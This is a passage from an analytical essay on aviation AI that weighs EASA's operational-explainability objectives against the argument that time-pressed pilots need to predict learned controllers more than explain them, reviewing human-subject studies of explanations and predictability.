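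Other kinds of explanation would do better here than local attribution. A surrogate tree fitted to A would have a branch for airspeed at 300 feet. A counterfactual that varied height would show that A goes around at 300 feet and that B does not. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on local attribution for forecasts, but only experiments can settle whether explanations in general help people predict a system. The example also suggests displaying a message such as "Will go around at 300 feet if above 145 knots", which gives the pilot both a reason and a forecast.

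### EASA's objectives for operators

EASA separates the explainability that engineers and investigators need from operational explainability, which gives end users understandable information on how an AI-based system reached its results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which describes a decision aid for en-route traffic, divides EASA's audiences into three groups: developers, end users, and the organisations that govern and maintain the system.

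Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper sets ten objectives for operational explainability. The table condenses them and applies them to the approach network.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Approach network |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for explanation of each output that matters to a task | A go-around needs more explanation than a small thrust correction |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Show "too fast to land" instead of a score of 0.81 |
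| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant, so that users can judge whether the action is appropriate | Show the airspeed beside the limit |
| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Fit the level of detail to the task, situation, expertise and trust, and let users adjust it if the system allows | One line on approach, a page after landing |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Define when explanations are available, and provide more on request | Announce a likely go-around at 600 feet |
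| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Airspeed really did cause the go-around |
| EXP-18 | Train users to handle warnings about operating conditions and low confidence | Practise taking over in winds outside the tested range |
| EXP-19 | Report unsafe operating conditions in time for users to act | Warn of such winds while the aircraft is still high |

EXP-18 and EXP-19 depend on monitoring that other objectives require. The system should estimate its confidence in each output and check that its inputs remain within the operational design domain. For a busy pilot, a warning that the wind is outside the tested range may be more useful than an explanation of how the network used the wind data, because the warning is directly relevant to deciding whether to take over.

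Under EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal of the action, the context the system considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. The sources matter when two pilots are using different weather reports and need to agree on one. An explanation with all of these would take a long time to read, and EASA accepts that designers must balance detail against the mental effort of absorbing it.

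EXP-17, on validity, comes closest of the ten to requiring faithfulness, but it is among the least developed. EASA sketches ways to comply with EXP-11 to EXP-16 but not with EXP-17, and does not say which tests an explanation should pass. An applicant could satisfy most of the list with a false explanation that was clear, brief and well timed.

How much explanation EASA expects depends on the system's level. For the simplest Level 1 systems, such as an improved traffic display, it considers existing human-factors rules such as CS 25.1302 sufficient. It expects more from systems that recommend a decision, and still more from those that share tasks with a person. At the top of Level 3, no explanation is needed because there is no end user to inform.

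None of the ten objectives requires the applicant to measure predictability. EASA mentions it in Issue 2 as one of several factors that may influence a user's trust. CS 25.1302 partly makes up for this in the cockpit, and EASA considers that rule a valid starting point for AI. EASA says the European rules for air traffic control contain no equivalent human factors requirements for equipment design on which it could build new ones for AI.

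### Timing and latent explainability

EASA's advice on timing comes close to putting predictability first. The more information concerns short-term, tactical action, the more the system should provide it beforehand. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the change affects the aircraft's performance and a surprise could startle them. The crew need to know what is about to happen, but the system can give the reason briefly or not at all.

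EASA wrote that in a time-critical situation there will be "no need or benefit" for the user in getting an explanation in real time, and it lists this among the cases where the explanation can follow the action. This supports the view that operators short of time need to anticipate the system more than they need its reasons, but the guidance is non-binding and EASA cites no experiment for the claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the advice under EXP-13, where EASA expects users in more time-critical situations to need concise explanations so that they can understand and follow the system's actions.

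The two passages are compatible if "time-critical" covers a range of time limits. A controller with 90 seconds to assess a proposed heading may benefit from a short reason, but a pilot at 100 feet probably will not. EASA does not give a threshold in seconds between the two cases. Under EXP-15, the applicant has to set that threshold for each system, and ought to test it with operators.

If an explanation arrives too late to use, users have to rely on their training. They learn beforehand how the system works and then "compute their own explanation" during the operation, which EASA calls latent explainability. A pilot who has learned that controller A goes around above 145 knots at 300 feet needs no message to understand why it has just done so. The pilot could also have used that knowledge to predict the go-around, so training that provides latent explainability can also improve predictability.

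*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that some AI calculations are so opaque that "no amount of theoretical training" would let pilots follow the reasoning, so the system must supply an extra layer of explanation. This is a fair objection to relying on training if following the reasoning means tracing it through the weights. But pilots don't need to trace the weights to learn when a controller will go around, provided that its behaviour is regular enough to teach. Latent explainability would fail if the go-around boundary were so irregular that no instructor could describe it, but a post-hoc explanation on a screen would do little to make that boundary easier to anticipate.

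### What the newer proposals keep

EASA's plans still include operational explainability. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency calls it and human-centred design key elements of Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. EXP-18 and EXP-19 fit that aim better than a display of Shapley values does.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Engineers can track the approach network's arithmetic but cannot readily understand it. If the association requires both tracking and understanding, its standard would exclude most neural networks from the cockpit, even those that pilots found predictable.

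The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper (June 2026) still separates operational explainability from the explainability that developers and investigators need, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the issue's opening chapters. The post describes operational explainability as providing the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. EASA likewise wrote in its September 2026 conference paper that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

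That principle leaves room for giving no explanation during an emergency, but it falls short of the statement in Issue 2. Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 3 nor its conference paper mentions latent explainability or repeats the "no need or benefit" wording. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on that concept or wording would have to cite the 2024 text and check it against Issue 3 once EASA finalizes it.

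## The argument that time-pressed operators need predictability more than explanation

EASA's view is that operators gain nothing from real-time explanations in time-critical situations. The argument for this view has four premises, and parts of it predate the current interest in neural networks.

1. In some phases of flight, the time to act is shorter than the time to read, judge and use an explanation.
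2. An operator catches a fault by noticing that the system has departed from what the operator expected.
3. An explanation that arrives after the action cannot supply that expectation.
4. People can anticipate a system without knowing its internals.

The conclusion is that operators in those phases need predictability, and that explanation cannot replace it. It does not apply to the diversion planner, whose users have minutes to read an explanation, or to explanations for certifiers and investigators. A 2019 US National Academies panel, *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, drew the same contrast by asking how the need for explanation differs between when a plane is moving and when people review events afterwards.

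### Positions behind the argument

The emphasis on predictability comes from research on teamwork. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that people who depend closely on one another can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what the others will do. They wanted software agents to be predictable too, acting "neither capriciously nor unobservably". Their aviation example was the flight management system, which often left airline pilots asking Wiener's three questions. They wrote that to be predictable enough, an agent must make its targets, state, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious, but they did not list an explanation of how it computed them.

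*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) names three requirements for joint work between people and robots. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each party acts regularly enough that the other can rely on its actions when planning. Directability means each party can influence what the other does.

Explanation is not a fourth requirement. Johnson and colleagues discuss a field study in which scientists working with a robot in the desert had trouble understanding why it had made certain decisions, and they class this as a problem of predicting the robot. That classification fits the argument, but a critic could reply that it settles the question by definition, since scientists who ask why a robot did something may simply want to know why.

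Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, studies situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Endsley (2019) described explainability in conference slides titled *Explainable and Transparent AI* as often backward-looking, focused on why, and separate from the system's outputs. She used "transparency" in a narrower sense, to mean real-time information built into the operator's interface. Endsley (2023) kept the distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, writing that current and forward-looking displays best support situation awareness, while explainable AI is mainly backward-looking and helps people build mental models, their beliefs about how a system works.

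Endsley only partly supports the argument. The 2019 slides list the reasons for a system's behaviour, meaning its current goal and the logic that led to the behaviour, among the things operators need to understand. Endsley would therefore show operators these reasons on the display during the flight.

### Six seconds of reading

Suppose a 25-word explanation appears when an aircraft is at 500 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate on a three-degree approach. A pilot who reads 250 words a minute needs 6 seconds to finish it, and the aircraft loses 150 feet before the pilot has judged the explanation or touched the controls. These figures are illustrative and don't come from cockpit measurements, and 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for someone with nothing else to watch.

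At 500 feet, the explanation is expensive but might still be usable, because 14 seconds remain before the aircraft would reach the ground. If the same message appears at 200 feet, 2 seconds remain, half the time that MCAS's designers allowed for a pilot's response. In general, an explanation can affect the outcome only if

t_read + t_judge + t_act ≤ t_available,

where t_available ends at the last moment when acting would still work. That moment comes before the aircraft reaches the ground, since stopping a descent takes height too. Premise 1 is therefore true of some phases, but the height at which they begin depends on the message, the rate of descent and the aircraft.

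Messages can be much shorter than 25 words. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) recommends explanations that last 2 to 3 seconds under time pressure and longer ones in calm periods. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute would lose 50 to 75 feet in 2 to 3 seconds, and a coloured symbol might take less time to read. But a message that short explains very little. A pilot can use the words "too fast" because training has already taught the pilot what the network does when the aircraft is too fast. Without that training, the pilot would have to guess whether to expect a landing or a go-around. Displays that work at a glance weaken premise 1, but they depend on the expectation that premise 2 is about.

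Recent work that favours explanation also warns about overload. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cautions that too much detail could delay operators' own decisions at a critical moment. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, which calls for air traffic agents to explain their plans, says it is neither helpful nor practical for an assessor to see every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time.

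Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turned the idea of overload into a mathematical model. A user's sense of control drifts up or down at a rate

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²,

where I is the amount of information shown and the other terms are constants. The user gives up on the system once the sense of control falls below a limit set by working memory. With the constants that Margondai and Mouloua chose, the drift turns negative when I passes about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

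This supports premise 1 less than it might seem to. Margondai and Mouloua tested the model only in simulation, without human participants, so their results show that the algebra is consistent but not that people behave this way. Simulated users given a constant high level of information give up after about 25 minutes, a timescale closer to a tiring desk session than to the last seconds of an approach. In the model, information becomes more valuable as a deadline nears, so users should get more of it, which is nearly the opposite of the argument's conclusion. Decisions in the simulations were also better with maximum information than with none (6.4 against 4.1 on the model's quality scale).

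### Noticing that something is wrong

Premise 2 fits what pilots say about their work. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. They described monitoring as a search for deviations. One said that he does not interpret the hydraulic pressure, only checks that the reading is in the green range. Checklists work similarly. Each step should produce a known response, and if it doesn't, the crew knows that the checklist may not fit the problem. Four interviews are weak evidence, however, and people are poor judges of their own vigilance. Zhang and colleagues advised caution about the pilots' claim to have no difficulty with monitoring.

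The interviews also support an objection to this argument, because pilots wanted to know the system's reasons especially when its suggestion differed from what they expected. A surprised pilot knows that something is wrong, but not whether the system or the pilot is mistaken. If the approach network goes around when the captain expected a landing, an explanation could show whether it malfunctioned or responded to a wind shift that the captain missed.

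On approach, the captain can often manage without settling it, since climbing away is usually safe either way. There is no such safe default when, for example, two aircraft are seconds from colliding, because a climb may save them and a descent may not. Crews therefore learn a rule in advance, which is to follow the collision-avoidance advisory without first working out the reason for it. This practice supports the argument, although it relies on the advisory being right far more often than the pilot's own judgement would be.

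A predictable system can also be consistently wrong. If the approach network always flew slightly too low at one airport, crews who often landed there would come to expect it and would not see it as a fault. The Delphi study *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that failures can be predictable.

The reply is that a crew needs to know both what the system will do and what safe flight requires. A crew that knows both can step in before a predictable failure, which it could not do if the failure came at random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so their owners can tell in advance when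 not to use them. This makes them preferable to two others that fail in no simple pattern. The reply does not help with errors that nobody has recognised, so predictability cannot replace testing whether the system is correct.

Some faults stay hidden until late. Klein and colleagues described automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew, who may learn of the trouble only when the automation is near its limit and then take over too late or unprepared. Even pilots who know exactly what to expect in normal flight can't detect the problem while the flight still looks normal. They need a display of how hard the automation is working, a form of what *Coactive Design* calls observability. According to Klein and colleagues, fixed alarm thresholds do this poorly because the system typically crosses them too early or too late. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the departure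 from normal flight is visible in time.

### Explanations before and after the action

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* states the idea behind premise 3 most directly. It argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. The paper's sense of predictability is broader than an operator's forecast of the next action. For example, it also covers a second program's estimate of whether the first will succeed.

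But explanations can come before the action, as in the message "Avoiding unstable debris ahead" from *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, or in training, as EASA's concept of latent explainability assumes. This rules out the claim that explanations are useless to busy operators, but not premise 3, which is narrower. In the debris message, "avoiding" is a forecast, and the rest helps the operator judge whether the action is sensible. An explanation in training likewise helps a pilot during an approach only if it has improved the pilot's forecasts. Its designer could check this with the forecasting test. If the scores were unchanged, the explanation would not have met the need, even if pilots liked it.

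An explanation that arrives after one action may also help with the next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) offers the opinion that, under time pressure, explanations will mainly improve mental models for future use, while decisions will rely on real-time displays. It adds that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. A debriefing after a surprising go-around could thus help an operator know what to expect on the next flight. Premise 3 is true of the action being explained but may be false of later ones, as long as nobody changes the software in between.

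Explanations can help operators who have time to weigh them. The committee cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which information about an agent's reasoning raised participants' correct use of its recommendations by 11% and their correct rejection of them by 12%. The participants were deciding whether to accept advice, which is closer to an air traffic controller assessing a proposed heading than to an operator supervising a manoeuvre already under way.

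The committee also recorded a dispute about displays. Some researchers, including Endsley, want more real-time information for systems that learn, because operators' mental models of these systems go out of date. Others believe that people in demanding military operations will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system during the operation, so they must get the information in training, planning or debriefing. If the second group is right, premise 1 applies to many displays as well as to explanations, and operators will have to form nearly all of their expectations beforehand. The committee left the matter to further research.

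### Anticipating without knowing why

People can predict what lifts and dogs will do without knowing how either works inside. Premise 4 extends this to flight automation, and Johnson and colleagues give it some support. They say predictability can rest on prior agreements or on models of the other party, and such a model can be as simple as an interface element that people learn in training. Klein and colleagues offer less support, having observed that people readily hand tasks to simple deterministic mechanisms with well-designed, transparent workings, but are usually reluctant to trust complex agents as much.

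The best objection to premise 4 is that people who know why a system behaves as it does can predict what it will do in cases they have never seen. Suppose one pilot has learned from practice that the approach network goes around if the airspeed is above 145 knots at 300 feet. Another has learned that it does this because the engineers penalised landings that used too much runway. On a wet runway, where stopping takes more runway, the second pilot would expect the network to go around at a lower speed, while the first would have no basis for a new prediction.

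The second pilot would be wrong, because the runway surface is not among the network's inputs and a wet runway would not change its output. The pilot reasoned as a human colleague would. Klein and colleagues point out that people often predict teammates by consulting their own thinking, which does not usually work with machines. An explanation in terms of human goals could encourage this mistake.

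The objection still has force, because the pilot would have predicted correctly after learning that the network receives no information about the runway surface. That is a simple fact about the system's internals, and it is the kind Endsley put first among the things operators need to understand: what information the system has and lacks about the situation. Premise 4 is easiest to defend if it is limited to the claim that people can anticipate a system without knowing its weights or calculations.

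*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems, and says explanation can control some risks by helping users avoid certain mishaps. But if the network's behaviour were too irregular to teach to pilots, a pilot who relied on explanations would predict it no better than one who relied on practice.

### Manoeuvres that a crew would not expect

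Demanding predictability might rule out better flying. A network could discover a way of handling gusts that no pilot would think of, but a rule that pilots must be able to foresee the network's actions would discourage engineers from using it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends putting predictability ahead of performance, but concedes that original, unpredictable outputs are one of the reasons for using AI. Klein and colleagues similarly noted that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable.

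Whether it is worth accepting more controller errors in exchange for predictability depends on how many of them the crew catches. The rate of uncaught errors is the controller's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the crew fails to catch in time. Suppose a predictable controller makes 4 dangerous errors in 10,000 approaches and crews catch 90% of them. A less predictable controller makes only 2, but crews catch 60% because they are less sure what it should be doing. The predictable controller leaves 0.4 uncaught errors per 10,000 approaches, and the less predictable one leaves 0.8.

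These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the inventive controller made fewer than 1 dangerous error in 10,000 approaches, it would be the safer of the two even with weaker supervision. The calculation also leaves out crews who take over from a correct but surprising manoeuvre and make things worse, which would count against the inventive controller. So the argument is strongest for systems that still need a person to catch their errors, and it weakens as that need declines. At EASA's Level 3, where nobody is in a position to step in, the argument would mostly concern other people affected by the flight, such as the tower controller.

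Designers can also avoid much of the conflict by choosing which actions have to be predictable. Pilots do not need to foresee every pitch command if they can foresee the path and the go-around. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for enough predictability to support the joint task rather than the maximum. Klein and colleagues describe policies, which are explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. A policy might forbid the approach network from straying more than a set distance from the planned path. The network could then respond to gusts in unfamiliar ways within that limit, and the crew would know that any larger deviation was a fault.

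### Explanation as something owed

Operators and others may be entitled to an explanation even if it does not help anyone fly the aircraft. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls explainability a central requirement because regulators, technicians and sometimes lawyers or investigators have to deal with these systems, as well as their users. Most of these people have time to read an explanation, and engineers can record one for them without showing it to a pilot at 200 feet, so this requirement is compatible with the argument.

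The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) ask for more in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025). They say that an AI system should only ever present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome. The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, should choose among them and start any action, and should be able to override any automation that the AI feeds. They argue that pilots must keep a degree of control, understanding and authority that matches their accountability for the results of AI-assisted decisions.

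A record read after the flight would not satisfy this demand, because the associations want pilots to understand the options while choosing. That is reasonable for a diversion. In the last seconds of an approach, a pilot could not compare options and their confidence levels in time, and the approach network does not offer options anyway. The associations' rule would keep such a network out of the cockpit. Their dispute with a manufacturer would be about whether a learned controller should have the authority to make the choice, and premise 1 does not settle that. If anything, a manufacturer who says the pilot has no time to understand the system's choice gives the associations a reason to refuse the system.

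If regulators did allow the network, accountability would also require predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that liability for harm from AI depends on whether the risk was foreseeable. It would hardly be fair for an airline to blame a captain for failing to stop a descent that nobody with the captain's training could have foreseen, even if a clear explanation appeared on the screen a few seconds later.

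## Whether explanations help people predict a system

Forward simulation tests whether an explanation helps people predict a system. People forecast the system's next output, and the score is again the share of correct forecasts. If the explanation helps, people who have seen it should score higher than those who have not. Explanations have raised scores in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. People's sense of how well they can predict a system has been a poor guide to their accuracy.

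### A scale for the feeling

In *Perceived System Predictability* (July 2026), Schuff, Adel and Vu developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable people feel a system is, and compared the answers with their actual forecasts. The paper divides perceived predictability into three facets. Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system to know how it behaves, which a captain on a third flight with the approach network would mostly lack. Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently and not at random. Watching a random system for longer will not make it easier to predict. Effective predictability is the overall sense of being able to predict what the system will do next.

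The scale has six statements, two for each facet, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." People rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Schuff and colleagues began with 60 candidate statements and narrowed them down with the help of six experts, 25 interviews and a trial with 200 people. In the trial, scores on the three facets correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90. People seem to barely distinguish the facets, so averaging them loses little information.

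One of the six statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions," is about explanation more than prediction. Showing people reasons could raise the score through that item alone, even if nobody felt better able to predict the system.

### Forecasting a judge of restaurant reviews

For the main experiment, Schuff and colleagues recruited another 200 online workers and showed them a program that labels short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up fixed scores for the words and handles negation badly, so it labels "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each worker studied 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, then predicted its decisions on 20 new sentences and filled in the scale.

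Six groups of 25 saw the plain program. Each group got either no explanation, a heatmap colouring the words that counted most, or a bar chart of the same numbers, and half the groups could also type in their own sentences. Two more groups got no explanation and saw a version of the program that added random noise to each word's score. The explanations were guaranteed to be faithful because they showed the word scores the program used to make its decisions.

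The table compares each version with the program without explanations. The first two rows apply to people who did not type in their own sentences. The noise rows are converted from the paper's coefficients, assuming these are the standard polynomial contrasts for three ordered levels.

| Version | Felt predictability (7-point scale) | Correct forecasts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar charts | −0.08 | +4 |
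| Heatmaps | +0.22 | +5 |
| Medium noise | +0.1 | −15 |
| High noise | +0.1 | −17 |

The clearest difference in feeling was between the two kinds of explanation. Heatmaps scored 0.30 points above bar charts (p = 0.010), about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, although both showed the same information. The item about reasons is unlikely to account for this difference on its own, because it would have had to rise by 1.8 points. Among people who had typed in their own sentences, heatmaps had no such estimated advantage.

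The 0.30 figure is adjusted for people's trust in the program and their score on a related questionnaire, so it is not a plain difference between group averages. That questionnaire has its own items on predictability, and its scores correlated with the new scale at 0.86. Adjusting for such a similar measure can hide part of an effect or distort it.

Explanation format had no significant effect on forecasts (p = 0.24), but explanations may still have an effect. The standard error on the heatmap estimate is about 3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a tiny loss to a gain of about 11 points.

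The noise result is much firmer. Random behaviour was bound to make forecasts worse, but people did not feel less able to predict the program, even though the 20 examples included repeated sentences that could reveal its inconsistency. Across all participants, the correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. In a model that adjusted for other factors, people who found the program more predictable forecast somewhat better, while those who trusted it more forecast worse.

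People can notice randomness in other settings. In the trial of the scale, the program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and people rated a highly inconsistent version about two points lower than a consistent one. Schuff and colleagues suspect that restaurant reviews gave people an illusion of understanding, because everyone has an opinion about whether a review is positive. Pilots have strong opinions about how to fly an approach, so in this respect the approach network is more like the reviews than the shapes, which nobody has an opinion about how to classify.

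### When explanations raised accuracy

Explanations helped more in one part of an earlier experiment. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates on two neural networks, one judging film reviews and the other predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' decisions before and after seeing one of five types of explanation. Half of those decisions were wrong, so students could not score well by just giving the correct answer.

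Some students took a forward test. Others took a counterfactual test, in which they saw an input and the network's decision, then predicted its decision on a changed version of the input. A pilot would face a similar question if told why the approach network continued at 150 knots and then asked what it would do at 155.

LIME, an attribution method, raised the accuracy of students' forecasts on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points, also with a margin of 9. No other method produced a clear gain, and a display combining four methods changed accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. The two clear gains came from 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict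 whether their forecasts were right.

Simplifying the system itself had a more dependable effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates most accurately, and people who saw the eight-feature formula did so least accurately. Showing the formula therefore helped only when it had two features.

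Being able to predict the model's output did not help people catch its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which gave a far too high price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The difference almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a message saying that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

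This result supports the earlier point that a crew must know what safe flight requires as well as what the system will do. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. Airlines' stabilised-approach rules could help a crew in the same way, because they set acceptable speeds and descent rates before anyone sees what the automation does.

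### How accurate an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of the explanation. Their 200 online participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted 20 more of the AI's decisions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

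Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% when the heatmap overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 54% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to count as a real drop. But at 70% most people were close to guessing, so a moderately unfaithful explanation was nearly useless for prediction. People's confidence fell less than their accuracy. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with the best.

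The task favoured explanations, because the stretch that determined each decision was hard to find without a heatmap. Even so, only 23 of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule the AI used, while nine described a wrong rule and two found no pattern. Short written answers are a crude test of what someone knows, but this result fits the idea that people can predict a system without being able to say why it acts.

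### Agents that act over time

A controller makes a series of connected decisions, so game-playing agents are a closer comparison than classifiers. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, bars showing the agent's predicted reward for each action, both, or neither. Because the explanations came after each prediction, they could only help with later predictions, like a debriefing after a flight.

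People who saw both explanations described the agent's strategy significantly better at the end than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But at three of the decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's actions least accurately of the four groups, and the group with none predicted them most accurately. Some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, while one person with neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

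People who saw reward bars did forecast better than the rest at three other points, all with an enemy tank on the map. At one of these, though, the agent attacked a different enemy instead of the tank, and 77% of all participants were wrong. Anderson and colleagues analysed the forecasts situation by situation, without an overall test, and found no sign that any group improved with experience. Fourteen decisions may have been too few for explanations of past actions to improve forecasts.

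The explanations also took time to absorb. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others, whereas a pilot below 200 feet has about 16 seconds.

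Reward bars helped some participants notice a flaw in the agent, a benefit that would matter more to an engineer or certifier. The agent had learned to expect penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

Explanations helped in other studies of agents. Anderson and colleagues cite an online study of 120 people and an agent playing StarCraft II, in which explanations did better than the alternatives on measures that included a prediction task. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour and had a language model turn the relevant branch into a sentence. Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful as explanations written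 by a human expert.

One of their examples shows why this might work. A simulated rescue robot either clears rubble as soon as it finds it or explores every room first. An observer who sees it move east cannot tell which strategy it is following, but the explanation states it. A mode display gives a pilot similar information, and a label reading "exploring first" might have worked as well as a sentence of reasons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also observed that participants struggled to spot false statements in explanations.

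Language models' explanations of their own answers can also carry useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations raised the accuracy of other language models' forecasts by 4 to 11 percentage points, and that the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong forecasts. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make such forecasts without relying on the explanations, so their scores cannot replace tests on people.

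### Feeling sure on the approach

A false feeling of predictability is dangerous for someone monitoring an aircraft because it leads them to check less often. Suppose, using invented intervals, that a pilot who is unsure about the approach network looks at its output every 2 seconds, while one who feels sure looks every 6. If the network starts to do something unexpected, the first pilot will notice after 1 second on average and the second after 3. At 12 feet per second, the second pilot's aircraft loses 36 feet on average before the pilot notices, and 72 feet at worst.

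The noise result in the restaurant experiment is the most worrying, because people did not feel less sure of their predictions under noise. A pilot would get to know the network mostly on calm days, and would need to feel less sure and check more often if its behaviour became erratic in gusting wind. A display that raised confidence without improving the pilot's predictions of the network would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, though the rise that Schuff and colleagues measured was small and they did not test whether it changed anyone's behaviour. Too little confidence is also a problem, since a pilot may take over from a network that is flying correctly.

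Manufacturers should therefore not judge an explanation display by asking pilots whether they like it or feel they understand the system. Certification authorities already do not accept questionnaires alone as evidence of compliance with 25.1302, and these experiments support that policy.

### From online participants to flight crews

Schuff and colleagues do not expect their effects to be the same size in high-stakes settings or long-term use. Their participants had seen 20 examples, and the median session in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues lasted about 12 minutes. Pilots would have days of training. After that much training, explanations might add little, or pilots might have learned to use them better. None of these experiments can show which would happen.

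Continuous control also differs from sorting reviews because each review is a separate case, while an aircraft's speed and height a second from now depend on what they are now. A pilot can see a trend building, so forecasts a few seconds ahead should be easier. But the pilot also has other work and no time to study a display. If two explanations together overloaded people who had eight minutes, they are unlikely to help someone who has only a few seconds.

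Forward simulation also leaves out what may be the most useful kind of message, an explanation that states the system's next action. As *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, such an explanation would give away the answer in a test of next-action prediction. The message "Will go around at 300 feet if above 145 knots" comes close to stating the next action. Poor results for heatmaps and reward bars are therefore not evidence against announcing what the automation is about to do.

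People can misjudge how well they can predict a system. This finding is the most likely to apply to pilots, since it appeared with different tasks and with both students and online workers. Pilots may judge their own ability to predict a system more accurately, but a manufacturer would have to show that they do.

The missing experiment would put airline pilots in a simulator with a trained approach network and give everyone the same hours of preparation. One group would spend all of that time practising approaches, a second would spend part of it learning the network's rules from a surrogate tree, and a third would practise with short reasons on the display. All three groups would then take the frozen-simulator forecasting test on marginal approaches and say how sure they were of their answers. Next, the experimenters would make the network less consistent without telling the pilots, to see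 whether confidence fell along with accuracy. In separate runs without freezes, the network would occasionally make an error, and the experimenters would measure how long the pilot took to intervene. If pilots' scores varied as much as Baer and colleagues assumed for their participants, detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 47 pilots per group, or 141 in total. The authorities' minimum for certification trials is three to five crews.

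## Mental models of automation with modes and without them

On every flight, pilots repeatedly predict what conventional automation will do, mostly with the help of modes. A mode is a named, discrete state that determines which rule the automation follows. A pilot who knows the current mode and its rule can work out the next action without an explanation. A learned controller may have no modes, in which case pilots would have to base their mental model of it on something else.

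### How a mode supports a forecast

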